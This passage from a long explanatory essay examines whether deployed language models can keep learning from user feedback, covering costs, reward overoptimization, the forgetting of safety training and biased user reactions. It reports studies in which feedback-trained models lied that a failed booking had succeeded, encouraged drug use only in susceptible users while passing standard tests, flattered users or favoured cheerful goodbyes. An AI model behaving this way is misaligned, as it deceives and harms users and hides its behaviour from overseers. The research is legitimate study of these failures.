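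Training on these corrections raised the share of suggestions that users accepted from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. The gain extended to users outside the company and continued to grow as the researchers added data. This is good evidence that the signal is valuable, whether a company uses it every few hours or every few months. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes users are responsible for the outcome and so keep working until the result is correct. That assumption is reasonable for a programmer whose code has to run, but much less reasonable for someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and then closes the window.

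### Earlier research deployments

Before Cursor, researchers had shown that an agent could improve through repeated rounds of deployment and training. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2023) describes one built for CerealBar, a game in which two players collect matching sets of cards in a three-dimensional world. A human leader typed instructions and, while watching the agent carry them out, pressed a button for good or bad. Each press became a reward of +1 or −1.

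It wasn't always clear which action a press referred to, so the researchers allowed 0.2 seconds for human reaction time. Even then, only about 63 per cent of actions received feedback. A leader may not know whether a turn was wrong until several steps later, so the researchers also gave each unrated action the reward of the next rated one, if it came within eight actions. This raised the share of actions with a reward to 82 per cent. About 7 per cent of the rewards were wrong, with or without this step.

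After each round the researchers trained the agent from scratch on all the data collected so far and deployed it again. Over eleven rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose from 66.7 to 82.1 per cent. Most of the improvement came in the first six rounds. The experiment cost just under $16,000.

People also learn to work with a machine, for example by giving simpler instructions, which can make the machine seem to have improved. To separate the two effects, Suhr and Artzi ran the original agent again alongside the final one, without telling players which they had. The original now scored 70.4 per cent, although its weights had not changed since the first day, and the final agent scored 83.6. About a fifth of the total improvement therefore came from the players. In the commercial cases, any rise in acceptance over months may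 likewise partly reflect users who have learned what a tool is good at, unless the company compares old and new weights over the same period.

The players were paid crowdworkers who had passed a quiz and knew that their feedback would train the agent. They had time to watch each move and a reason to press the buttons honestly. These conditions are very different from those of a public product.

Meta's BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot with up to 175 billion weights, came closer to open conversation. Meta opened it to the US public in August 2022 and let people mark individual replies with a thumb up or down and explain what was wrong. The title of Meta's paper described it as an agent that "continually learns", but its weights did not change as people talked to it. Meta instead collected conversations and feedback from users who agreed to this, to train later models. This made BlenderBot 3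 an early public example of correction between versions. Meta had reason to be careful, since hostile users had got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse within a day of its launch in 2016.

### General-purpose chatbots by late 2026

No general-purpose chatbot appears to have gone further by early December 2026. A year earlier, in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) cited Cursor Tab as a model that its developer updated several times a day, but found no AI lab with a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* also described Claude and GPT models as fixed during use and updated in separate phases.

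Later research still treats learning from use as an unsolved problem. In June, *Position* (2026) urged developers to let deployed reinforcement learning systems keep learning from the rewards they receive. It argues that an agent that cannot behave perfectly, but can see a reward after deployment, loses performance indefinitely if it ignores that reward. Two months later, the central question of *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) was how a language model could keep improving from users' replies. The study used a fixed collection of logged conversations.

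The most likely exception would be Grok 4.5, because Cursor trained it jointly with SpaceXAI and had the necessary machinery. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* presents it as the company's first model built for more than software engineering. Its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers worked with agents, followed by reinforcement learning in environments Cursor built. The announcement doesn't mention live updates. Some company may update a chatbot this way without saying so, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative complains that developers reveal little about how often their models change. But such a company would have a commercial reason to advertise it, as Cursor did.

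The practice is spreading among specialised products. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, has raised $45 million for a platform that retrains openly available models on feedback from a customer's own application. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to train models for contract analysis and company valuation. The founders say people must stay in control of the training.

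### Why code was easier than conversation

Code editors get user feedback quickly and often. A Tab user accepts or ignores a suggestion almost at once, and Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of proposing an edit. The volume matters because a single reaction carries little information. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the training infrastructure, explained why in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times, and the training compares the attempts. With a real user, it gets only one attempt. If that fails, the data doesn't show whether the model did badly or the task was nearly impossible, and only a very large number of other sessions can average out that uncertainty.

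Live learning also needed a model that was already good. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said in the same conversation that people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback. Cursor therefore taught Composer to reason and use tools in simulation before live training. Dzhulgakov called the live stage "the cherry on top". Suhr and Artzi's second experiment did improve a weak agent through live learning, but its users were crowdworkers paid to continue. The agent started with about a quarter of the usual human demonstrations, and its accuracy rose from 34.8 to 64.2 per cent in five rounds. Players rated only 2 per cent of the first round's interactions positively, and customers would probably have left.

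Cursor owned both the model and the editor, so it could see what happened after the model acted, which most developers of general models can't do. A chatbot company may know that someone asked for help with a letter to a landlord, but not whether the landlord replied. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that training servers usually have no access to the environment where the user works. The feedback is mostly text, such as an error message or a description of the outcome, and seldom a number that reinforcement learning could use directly.

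The narrowness of the task also helped. Every reaction to Tab bears on much the same question, whether a suggestion was worth showing at that point in the code. A chatbot user who replies "too long" to an explanation of a court ruling might want shorter answers on every subject, shorter answers about law, or just a summary before a meeting. The lesson might apply to all users or only to this one. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* identifies this as a central difficulty, because a single reply can imply several changes that belong to different circumstances, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. If a company applied the complaint to the shared weights, a law student who wanted the full explanation would get the summary too.

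Open conversation does contain something to learn from. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's original answer with the answer it would have given after seeing the user's next message, then trains the model towards the second. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, this improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction following without harming other abilities. But the conversations were stored, and the people in them never used the retrained model. The experiment therefore could not test what happens when a model's changed behaviour alters the reactions it learns from next, which is how Composer's trouble with clarifying questions arose.

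Even in programming, the fast cycle may not last. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge finished work. Cassano, who was trying to shorten the cycle at the time, expected to lengthen it again for this reason. Developers would then have the fewest chances to learn from users of long-running agents, the kind that Shah's argument fits best.

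## What does continuous updating cost, and does the model stay stable?

Cursor replaces Composer's weights about every five hours, so at least one company can afford to keep a model learning from its users. The developer of a general chatbot would face the same kinds of expense on a larger scale and have to preserve a much wider range of abilities with each update.

### What a live loop adds to the bill

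A developer that serves a frozen model pays mainly for the computers that run it. If the model keeps learning, the developer must also pay for fresh judgements of its answers, training, moving new weights onto the servers, and testing every checkpoint.

Paid judgements are expensive. Even in Suhr and Artzi's simple game, each instruction cost about 34 cents, and an expert's opinion of a legal or medical answer would cost far more. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, describes repeated rounds of labelling and retraining as effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming". Live learning appeals to companies in large part because users' reactions cost almost nothing to collect. These reactions may still need interpreting, and Meta paid annotators to judge the conversations its users supplied.

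The cost of training depends on whether the developer starts afresh in each round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, got by far their best results when they trained each new reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far. The cost of a round then grows in proportion to the number of rounds so far. If the first round costs one unit, the fifty-second costs 52, and a year of weekly rounds costs 1,378 units, compared with 52 if each round used only that week's data. With a five-hour cycle, which has about 1,750 rounds a year, a developer has little choice but to continue from the latest weights and train mainly on new data. This is cheap but causes most of the stability problems.

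Testing is harder to speed up. Automated tests need only computing time, although the developer has to pay for them 1,750 times a year. But a five-hour cycle leaves little time for expert testers like those who had doubts about OpenAI's flattering update, and none for a week-long trial like Meta's. By the time such a trial finished, the developer would have deployed more than thirty newer checkpoints.

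### Separate weights for each user or firm

These costs are manageable partly because all users share one set of weights. To write each token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory, and for a single user the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore batch many users' requests so that one reading serves them all. A model with 70 billion weights, such as the Llama model that Meta used for its characters, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If every user had a personal copy, the server would have to read another 140 gigabytes for each person in the batch, and a million users would need 140 million gigabytes of storage.

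The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* identifies cost as the main obstacle to models that change their weights separately for each user, but doesn't estimate it. Google's Titans, an experimental design the essay discusses, adds a small memory network that keeps training while the model reads. Each user's memory would still need its own computation, and the largest published test used a model with only 760 million weights. The essay predicts that the first commercial uses will be updates that a developer computes in advance and shares among many people. It also suggests that a large firm might pay for weights trained continually on its own documents, since a senior engineer can cost over $200,000 a year.

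Training small add-on weights takes fewer resources than updating the whole model. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin tables of numbers beside each large one. A square table with 8,192 rows has 67 million entries. A rank-32 add-on, whose thin tables are each 32 numbers wide, has about 524,000, or 0.8 per cent as many. At that ratio, a personal add-on for the 70-billion-weight model would take up about one gigabyte. The server can still batch the shared part of the work, but it must fetch and apply each person's add-on separately.

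In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke points out another drawback of add-ons. A firm's model might have been learning its code for six months when the developer releases a better one. The add-on was fitted to the old weights and may not work with the new ones, in which case the firm must either give up what its model has learned or keep using the older model. Goedecke also argues that training a model on a company's code has so far been an unreliable way to teach it how the code works. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it has some support from the amount of data Cursor Tab uses. Each checkpoint learns from tens of millions of requests, and few single firms could supply that many. Every separately trained copy would also need its own tests.

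### How a fixed reward model fails

Stability problems start with the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can train against a fixed reward model before real quality starts to fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to predict its choices. They then trained policies against these imperfect copies and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

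They measured a policy's distance from its starting point by d, the square root of the average of log[π_new(x) / π_start(x)]. That average is the same quantity that the brake in RLHF penalises. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, and the starting policy scores zero.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.4, values invented for illustration. The gold score is 1.45 at a distance of 2 and peaks at 1.79 at a distance of about 4.5. It falls to 0.79 at a distance of 10, and beyond 12.2 the policy is worse than before training. Whatever the values of a and b, the peak comes at 37 per cent of the distance at which the gain returns to zero. The imperfect reward model's own score keeps rising, so it doesn't show the decline.

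The same thing happens in best-of-N sampling, where a reward model picks one of several drafts. One question in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten drafts, a small reward model picked "A sponge". From a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The small model's score for its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisier than the average. From 30,000 drafts, the small model picked a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge, so the gold model's scores were evidently imperfect too.

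Gao and colleagues suggest two main causes. The first is that the reward model makes random errors, and training a policy for high scores partly selects for errors that raise the score. The policy then improves more slowly than its scores do, but this wouldn't by itself make it worse. They attribute the decline, and so the constant b, mostly to the second cause, distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

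Dropping the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to direct preference optimization and similar methods.

More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-weight gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain a policy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best gain by about 40 per cent. They also proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that no way of using the comparisons could improve on this rate. The proof assumes that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance, whereas a developer who keeps collecting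 feedback can use earlier comparisons to decide which to request next.

### What refreshing the reward model changes

If a policy goes wrong by moving away from the data, the obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons where it has arrived. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each:

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

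In the example above, one run to a distance of 10 yields 0.79, while five stages of length 2 yield 1.45 each, or 7.23 in total. The extra term reduces only the damage from distribution shift, not the damage from random errors in the reward model.

That forecast is too optimistic. It assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds with small models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward models improved, but for most methods the gains faded after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

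They also found that policies restarted from the original model each round were robust, while those that carried on from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Bai and colleagues started each week's policy afresh, and Meta appears to have done much the same with its versions. A deployed model that keeps training from its current weights lacks this protection, unless staff notice the fault and restore an earlier version.

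Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, updated the reward during training for writing short stories and planning AI alignment experiments, tasks that have no checkable answer. A strong Claude model, standing in for a human expert, critiqued and scored each piece of work. A weaker model learned to imitate this grading and supplied the reward. Every few hundred training steps, the researchers collected critiques of the policy's latest work and retrained the weaker model on them.

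For the stories, which Qwen3-8B wrote, 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 at each refresh produced about 80 per cent of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores, with as little as a twentieth of the expert judgements. With 20,000 critiques at the start and 10,000 at each refresh, Qwen3-8B achieved the full improvement with a third of the judgements. Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote the research plans, achieved the full improvement with a tenth of the judgements.

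Fresh feedback didn't prevent over-optimisation when it contained too little information. When the researchers trained a reward model only on the expert's numerical scores, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps after every refresh, even with as much data as in the largest run. Live training loops that rely on clicks may have the same problem, because a thumbs-up or an accepted suggestion is much more like a bare score than a critique.

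The experiments also give some idea of how much expert judgement checking requires. In a cheaper variant, which updated the grader's instructions instead of its weights, most of the expert's judgements went to detecting over-optimisation and choosing between graders. Measuring cleanly how well a grader agreed with the expert took about a thousand judgements. Two runs with the same data could also go wrong at different times by chance, so a developer can't rely on a stopping point that was safe in an earlier run.

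### Learning after every batch

A live loop would ideally update the policy and the reward model together after every small batch of feedback. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did this in the laboratory at Google DeepMind, as described in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion weights. They simulated human feedback with another reward model, which was based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on feedback from real people.

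For each of 64 prompts, the policy writes sixteen answers and the simulated person chooses between two of them. The reward model then changes slightly to make the observed choices more probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy changes next. For an answer Y that the reward model compares with another answer Y′, the direction of the change is

[p(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε] × ∇ log π(Y) − β × ∇D

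Here p is the reward model's prediction and D is the policy's distance from an anchor. The anchor is a running average of the policy's recent weights, so it moves with the policy but lags behind it. Unlike the usual constraint in RLHF, this one limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go.

The researchers use the small number ε, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to remedy a collapse seen in earlier online methods. Without the nudge, performance improved for a while and then "tanked". Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and returning to a checkpoint saved before the collapse avoided the damage, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

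In the rice example from the start, the reward model gives the safe answer a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Without the nudge, the first term pushes the safe answer up and the dangerous one down, each with a strength of 0.23. An invented nudge of 0.05 raises the upward push to 0.28 and lowers the downward push to 0.18.

Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the collapse happens, but related work suggests an answer. Making a bad answer less likely doesn't control what the policy writes instead, which may be worse. In *BAPO*'s (2025) experiments, including more low-probability tokens with negative signals in the updates hurt performance and made the model's output lose variety sooner. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses a constant shift much like the nudge. The shift weakens the push against poor answers and acts like imitation of the sampled answers, which keeps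 the policy close to text it already produces. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a similar effect and warns that the stability may reduce performance.

These analyses concern training on answers that are not a fair sample of the current policy's output. On a fair sample, the shift would cancel out on average. But Asghari and colleagues train partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen answers, which are not a fair sample, so the explanation plausibly applies to their method too.

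Their other innovation is to ask about the pairs that would teach the reward model most. They attach a hundred small networks to it, which adds less than 5 per cent to its size, and choose the two answers whose ranking varies most across these networks. For a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, the model would learn from a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" but not from one between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

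Choosing the wrong pairs of answers to compare can waste a great deal of feedback. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied an earlier method on a toy problem with one good answer and two bad ones. The method can get stuck comparing the bad answers with each other, because how either compares with the good one remains uncertain. Li and Yan proved that, with at least 16 per cent probability, the policy stays poor for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards divided by the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. That number is about 11,000 when the ratio is 10 and more than 240 million when it is 20.

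With both innovations, Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of 200,000 collected in advance. They extrapolate that a million comparisons would match a billion, but this thousandfold reduction depends on two fitted curves keeping their shape far beyond the data. Such large ratios are less surprising given Aouad and colleagues' finding that policies improve slowly as more data is collected in advance. When ten times more data barely improves a policy, a method that does somewhat better can need far fewer labels to reach the same result.

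The experiment shows that a policy and its reward model can learn together without collapsing, but they learned from a simulated person rather than live users. The simulated person answered every question, compared any two answers on request and had the same tastes throughout. On live traffic, a company would have to ask users to compare pairs of answers that it was unsure about, and most users would probably ignore the request.

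### What new training overwrites

Even with a perfect reward, continued training can damage a model, because the same weights help it solve equations, write in Hindi and refuse to explain how to make a bomb. Each training step changes those weights to improve performance on the current examples, without measuring the harm to other abilities. Researchers call the resulting loss of abilities catastrophic forgetting.

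Safety habits are especially easy to lose. A model learns them from a relatively small amount of training near the end, after learning from a vast amount of text that does not teach them. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that later training tends to pull a model back towards its original text-predicting behaviour. Other research it cites suggests that a model can stay safe through small changes to its weights and then lose its safeguards abruptly.

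Bach and colleagues trained two small open models on 3,000 harmless examples, picked at random from a general collection of instructions and answers. After the training, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, up from 2.1 per cent, and 9.8 per cent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, up from 3.2 per cent.

They then trained models on four harmless tasks in succession: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four stages, with ordinary training and several remedies.

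| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Brake towards the original model | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Selection of moderate examples | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

The brake from RLHF hardly helped. Elastic weight consolidation makes the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks harder to change, but it worked well on only one of the three models. O-LoRA gives each task add-on weights that change the model in directions the earlier tasks did not use. It protected safety fairly well, but on Qwen2.5 it lowered average task performance from 59.1 to 55.7 per cent. Limiting the size of each update on Qwen2.5 left the figure at 31.2 per cent.

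The last row is the researchers' own method. They calculate how strongly each example would change the weights and keep the 20 per cent closest to the middle. This gave the lowest average for every model in the table, although the results varied widely from stage to stage. It also better preserved other abilities. Ordinary training on medical questions lowered Qwen3-4B's score on school mathematics by 32.5 points, while training on the selected examples lowered it by 2.5. The selection increases the computation required by 51 per cent. Even with it, attacks on Qwen2.5 succeeded about five times as often as before training.

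The method might also work poorly for live learning. The most damaging examples were those that required the largest changes, often because they called for a short answer where the model usually wrote a long one. A user's correction that differs sharply from what the model wrote could look the same, so a developer who filtered out such examples would protect the model partly by ignoring the users who disagreed most with its answers.

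An older remedy is replay, which mixes earlier training examples into each update. Bach and colleagues wanted a method that works without a collection of safe examples, and they don't compare it with replay. A large developer already has such a collection. Meta retrained its reward models on every batch of comparisons collected so far, and the models kept their accuracy on the old batches. This suggests that replay works if the developer can pay for it.

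All of these experiments used small models trained to imitate fixed answers. Composer learns from rewards for its own output, so it may forget more or less than they did. Cursor's tests before each deployment would detect a loss of programming skill. A general chatbot could lose many more behaviors, including some that nobody has thought to test.

### Which costs are falling

The number of judgements needed is falling fastest, at least in the laboratory, where Ye and Benton, and separately Asghari and colleagues, cut it by a factor of ten or more. Training the reward model and the language model together in small steps also avoids the growing cost of starting again in every round. Goedecke guesses that OpenAI already trains its current model continuously in the background and releases versions of it. If so, the company already pays for much of the training that continuous updating would need,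 and releasing the results sooner would mainly add the cost of deployment and tests.

Other problems are harder to avoid. As long as the policy keeps changing, someone has to judge its new answers, because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. Each checkpoint also needs its own tests, since good results for one don't guarantee good results for the next. Giving each user separate weights multiplies those tests and makes it harder to process different users' requests in one batch, which raises the cost of serving. Developers can reduce forgetting, but only by spending more on computing or letting the model learn less from the new data.

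Cost is therefore a good reason not to give every user a chatbot with its own changing weights, but a weak reason to leave a shared model unchanged for months. Instability is a better reason to leave it unchanged. Goedecke argues that continuous learning is easy to start but hard to automate, because training goes wrong in ways that people have to notice and fix. Cursor's engineers had to do this twice with Composer, even though its users all wanted help with code. A general chatbot's developers would have to watch for similar faults in every subject people ask about.

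## Are users' reactions a sound measure of what to reward?

Even if a training loop is cheap to run and stable, its results depend on the quality of the judgements it learns from. The paid raters in RLHF follow written instructions and have to choose between two answers, whether or not the subject interests them. A user sees one answer, has no instructions and usually doesn't react. Users who do react have their own reasons, such as thanking the chatbot, getting a mistake corrected or encouraging it to break a rule.

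In the Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of its users. To learn those priorities, a developer has to ask users or watch them, and then interpret their reactions.

### From a reaction to a reward

The value learning essays pointed out that feedback can't correct a system until the system has some assumption about what the feedback means. A common assumption, used in the Bradley–Terry formula, is that people are more likely to choose better options and that their mistakes are random. Random mistakes cancel out over enough comparisons, but a shared habit does not. If many users click a heart to say goodbye, more data will make the reward model more confident that farewells are good answers.

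Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart. People using Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, could hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, and about one reply in a thousand got one. The researchers trained the model on a million examples, after raising the share with hearts to 10 per cent. They had to assume that every reply without a heart was a negative example, so a user who liked a reply but didn't give it a heart counted the same as one who disliked it.

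They had some grounds for choosing hearts. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies were more likely to be active in their second week. A share ten percentage points higher went with 8 per cent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. The reward model was also good at its narrow task of predicting hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests.

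A developer can therefore predict users' reactions very well without knowing whether the answers are good. The same reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

### Who reacts, and to what

The number of hearts an answer gets depends on how many people it satisfies and what share of them click. In a made-up example, a brief answer satisfies 900 of 1,000 readers and a chatty one satisfies 700. If one in 500 satisfied readers clicks after the brief answer and one in 100 after the chatty one, the brief answer gets about two hearts and the chatty one gets seven. A reward based on hearts would favour the chatty answer even though it satisfied fewer people.

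On Meta AI, hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a chat. Training the chatbot to get more hearts made it more cheerful and increased its use of exclamation marks. This is probably not what most people want. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 people from their conversations in WildChat. About 85 per cent seemed to prefer a serious, professional tone, and only 5 per cent a casual and humorous one. WildChat's users were not Meta's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people who click hearts may differ considerably from users in general.

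Written reactions are much more common. Jin and colleagues found that 27 per cent of all user messages in WildChat repeated an earlier request and included some feedback, while 1.25 per cent were praise. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied WildChat alongside LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection in which people were mostly testing and comparing chatbots. In 109 conversations, they labelled each message after the first as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to correct it, or asking for something the answer had left out.

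More than half of the later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. The researchers mostly agreed with each other on the labels, but GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the messages with feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none.

Praise was the less trustworthy kind of feedback. In both collections, the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found users congratulating the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many users praised a chatbot to coax it into harmful tasks. But in WildChat, requests that drew praise were unusually clear and demanding, which suggests that users were often praising good work. A training program that treats all praise alike would learn from both kinds.

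### Approval now and benefit later

A sincere and typical user can still approve of a harmful answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about personal disputes made people trust the model more and made them less willing to repair the relationship.

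Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar harm, which they call disempowerment, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. A conversation disempowers people when it leads them to believe false things, make moral judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. Usually the researchers could measure only the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom records what the person did next. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

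The researchers then examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The pattern held in every subject area.

A few conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Among these, ratings were well below average when users had adopted a judgement or taken an action that went against their values, often because they already regretted it. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and then written things like "it wasn't me". But ratings were still above average when users had come to believe something false. Users can only report harm they have noticed, so someone who doesn't realise they have been misled has no reason to press thumbs-down.

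These ratings applied to whole conversations, and the data can't show how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Some people may also want to be told what to do. The people who give ratings may change over time, too. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users complain about such mistakes, so emotional conversations could make up a larger share of the feedback even if they were no more frequent. A developer comparing this year's ratings with last year's might be comparing different groups of users.

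Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a conventional reward model would do better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. The automatic grader was noisy, but the result suggests that a conventional reward model is less biased towards disempowering answers than users' ratings are, though it does not select against them.

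### What models learn from approval

Han and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a model on users' approval. They made three versions of Meta AI that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted heart reactions from users. Training also rewarded all three for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

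| Weight on hearts | Rate of hearts in live use | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain is small in absolute terms, about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000, and it came with a clear loss of helpfulness as annotators had defined it. Replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, so the model learned to say goodbye. In one test conversation, the version with the highest weight answered each line of gibberish with another goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

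Training a model to use a warmer tone may make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11 points when the user's message included a belief about the answer.

An earlier study had produced much worse behaviour, though only in simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the latest ratings and then collected new ones.

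In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and its booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users in a therapy-like conversation wanted to return to a harmful habit, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of these users reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise that 2 per cent from details about their character and kept encouraging them, while giving the other 98 per cent suitable advice.

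Arithmetic shows why training leads to this and why a developer could miss it. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, and that encouragement gets a reward of +1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while good advice gets the opposite. Giving everyone good advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone encouragement averages −0.96. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and gives everyone else good advice averages 1. The reward is therefore highest when the model harms the susceptible group, but the average rises by only 0.04, and 98 conversations in 100 look the same as before. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the trained model and the original.

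Neither obvious remedy worked well. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning the weather. The filter was less likely to catch this behaviour.

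Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected problems, and real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones. Later work with real people supports part of the argument. Han and colleagues observed a live product learning a superficial way to earn hearts, and Sharma and colleagues found that real users approved of conversations that might mislead them. Neither study found a chatbot that had learned from feedback to single out vulnerable users.

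Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can use weaknesses that raters share, but not those of one particular rater. A user's messages, and any memory of earlier chats, give the model much more information about that user.

### When the system can change what people want

A system can earn more approval by changing the user's preferences, as well as by satisfying or exploiting the ones they already have. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the system can change θ as well as the outside world, and R_θ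 is the reward the person would give while in state θ.

The person's earlier and later selves may then disagree about what the system should do, and the developer has to decide whose judgement counts. Two of the possible totals are

real-time reward = R_θ0(step 0) + R_θ1(step 1) + R_θ2(step 2) + …

initial reward = R_θ0(step 0) + R_θ0(step 1) + R_θ0(step 2) + …

where θ0 is the person's state of mind at the start, θ1 the state one step later, and so on. The first total asks the person afresh at every step. The second applies the original preferences throughout.

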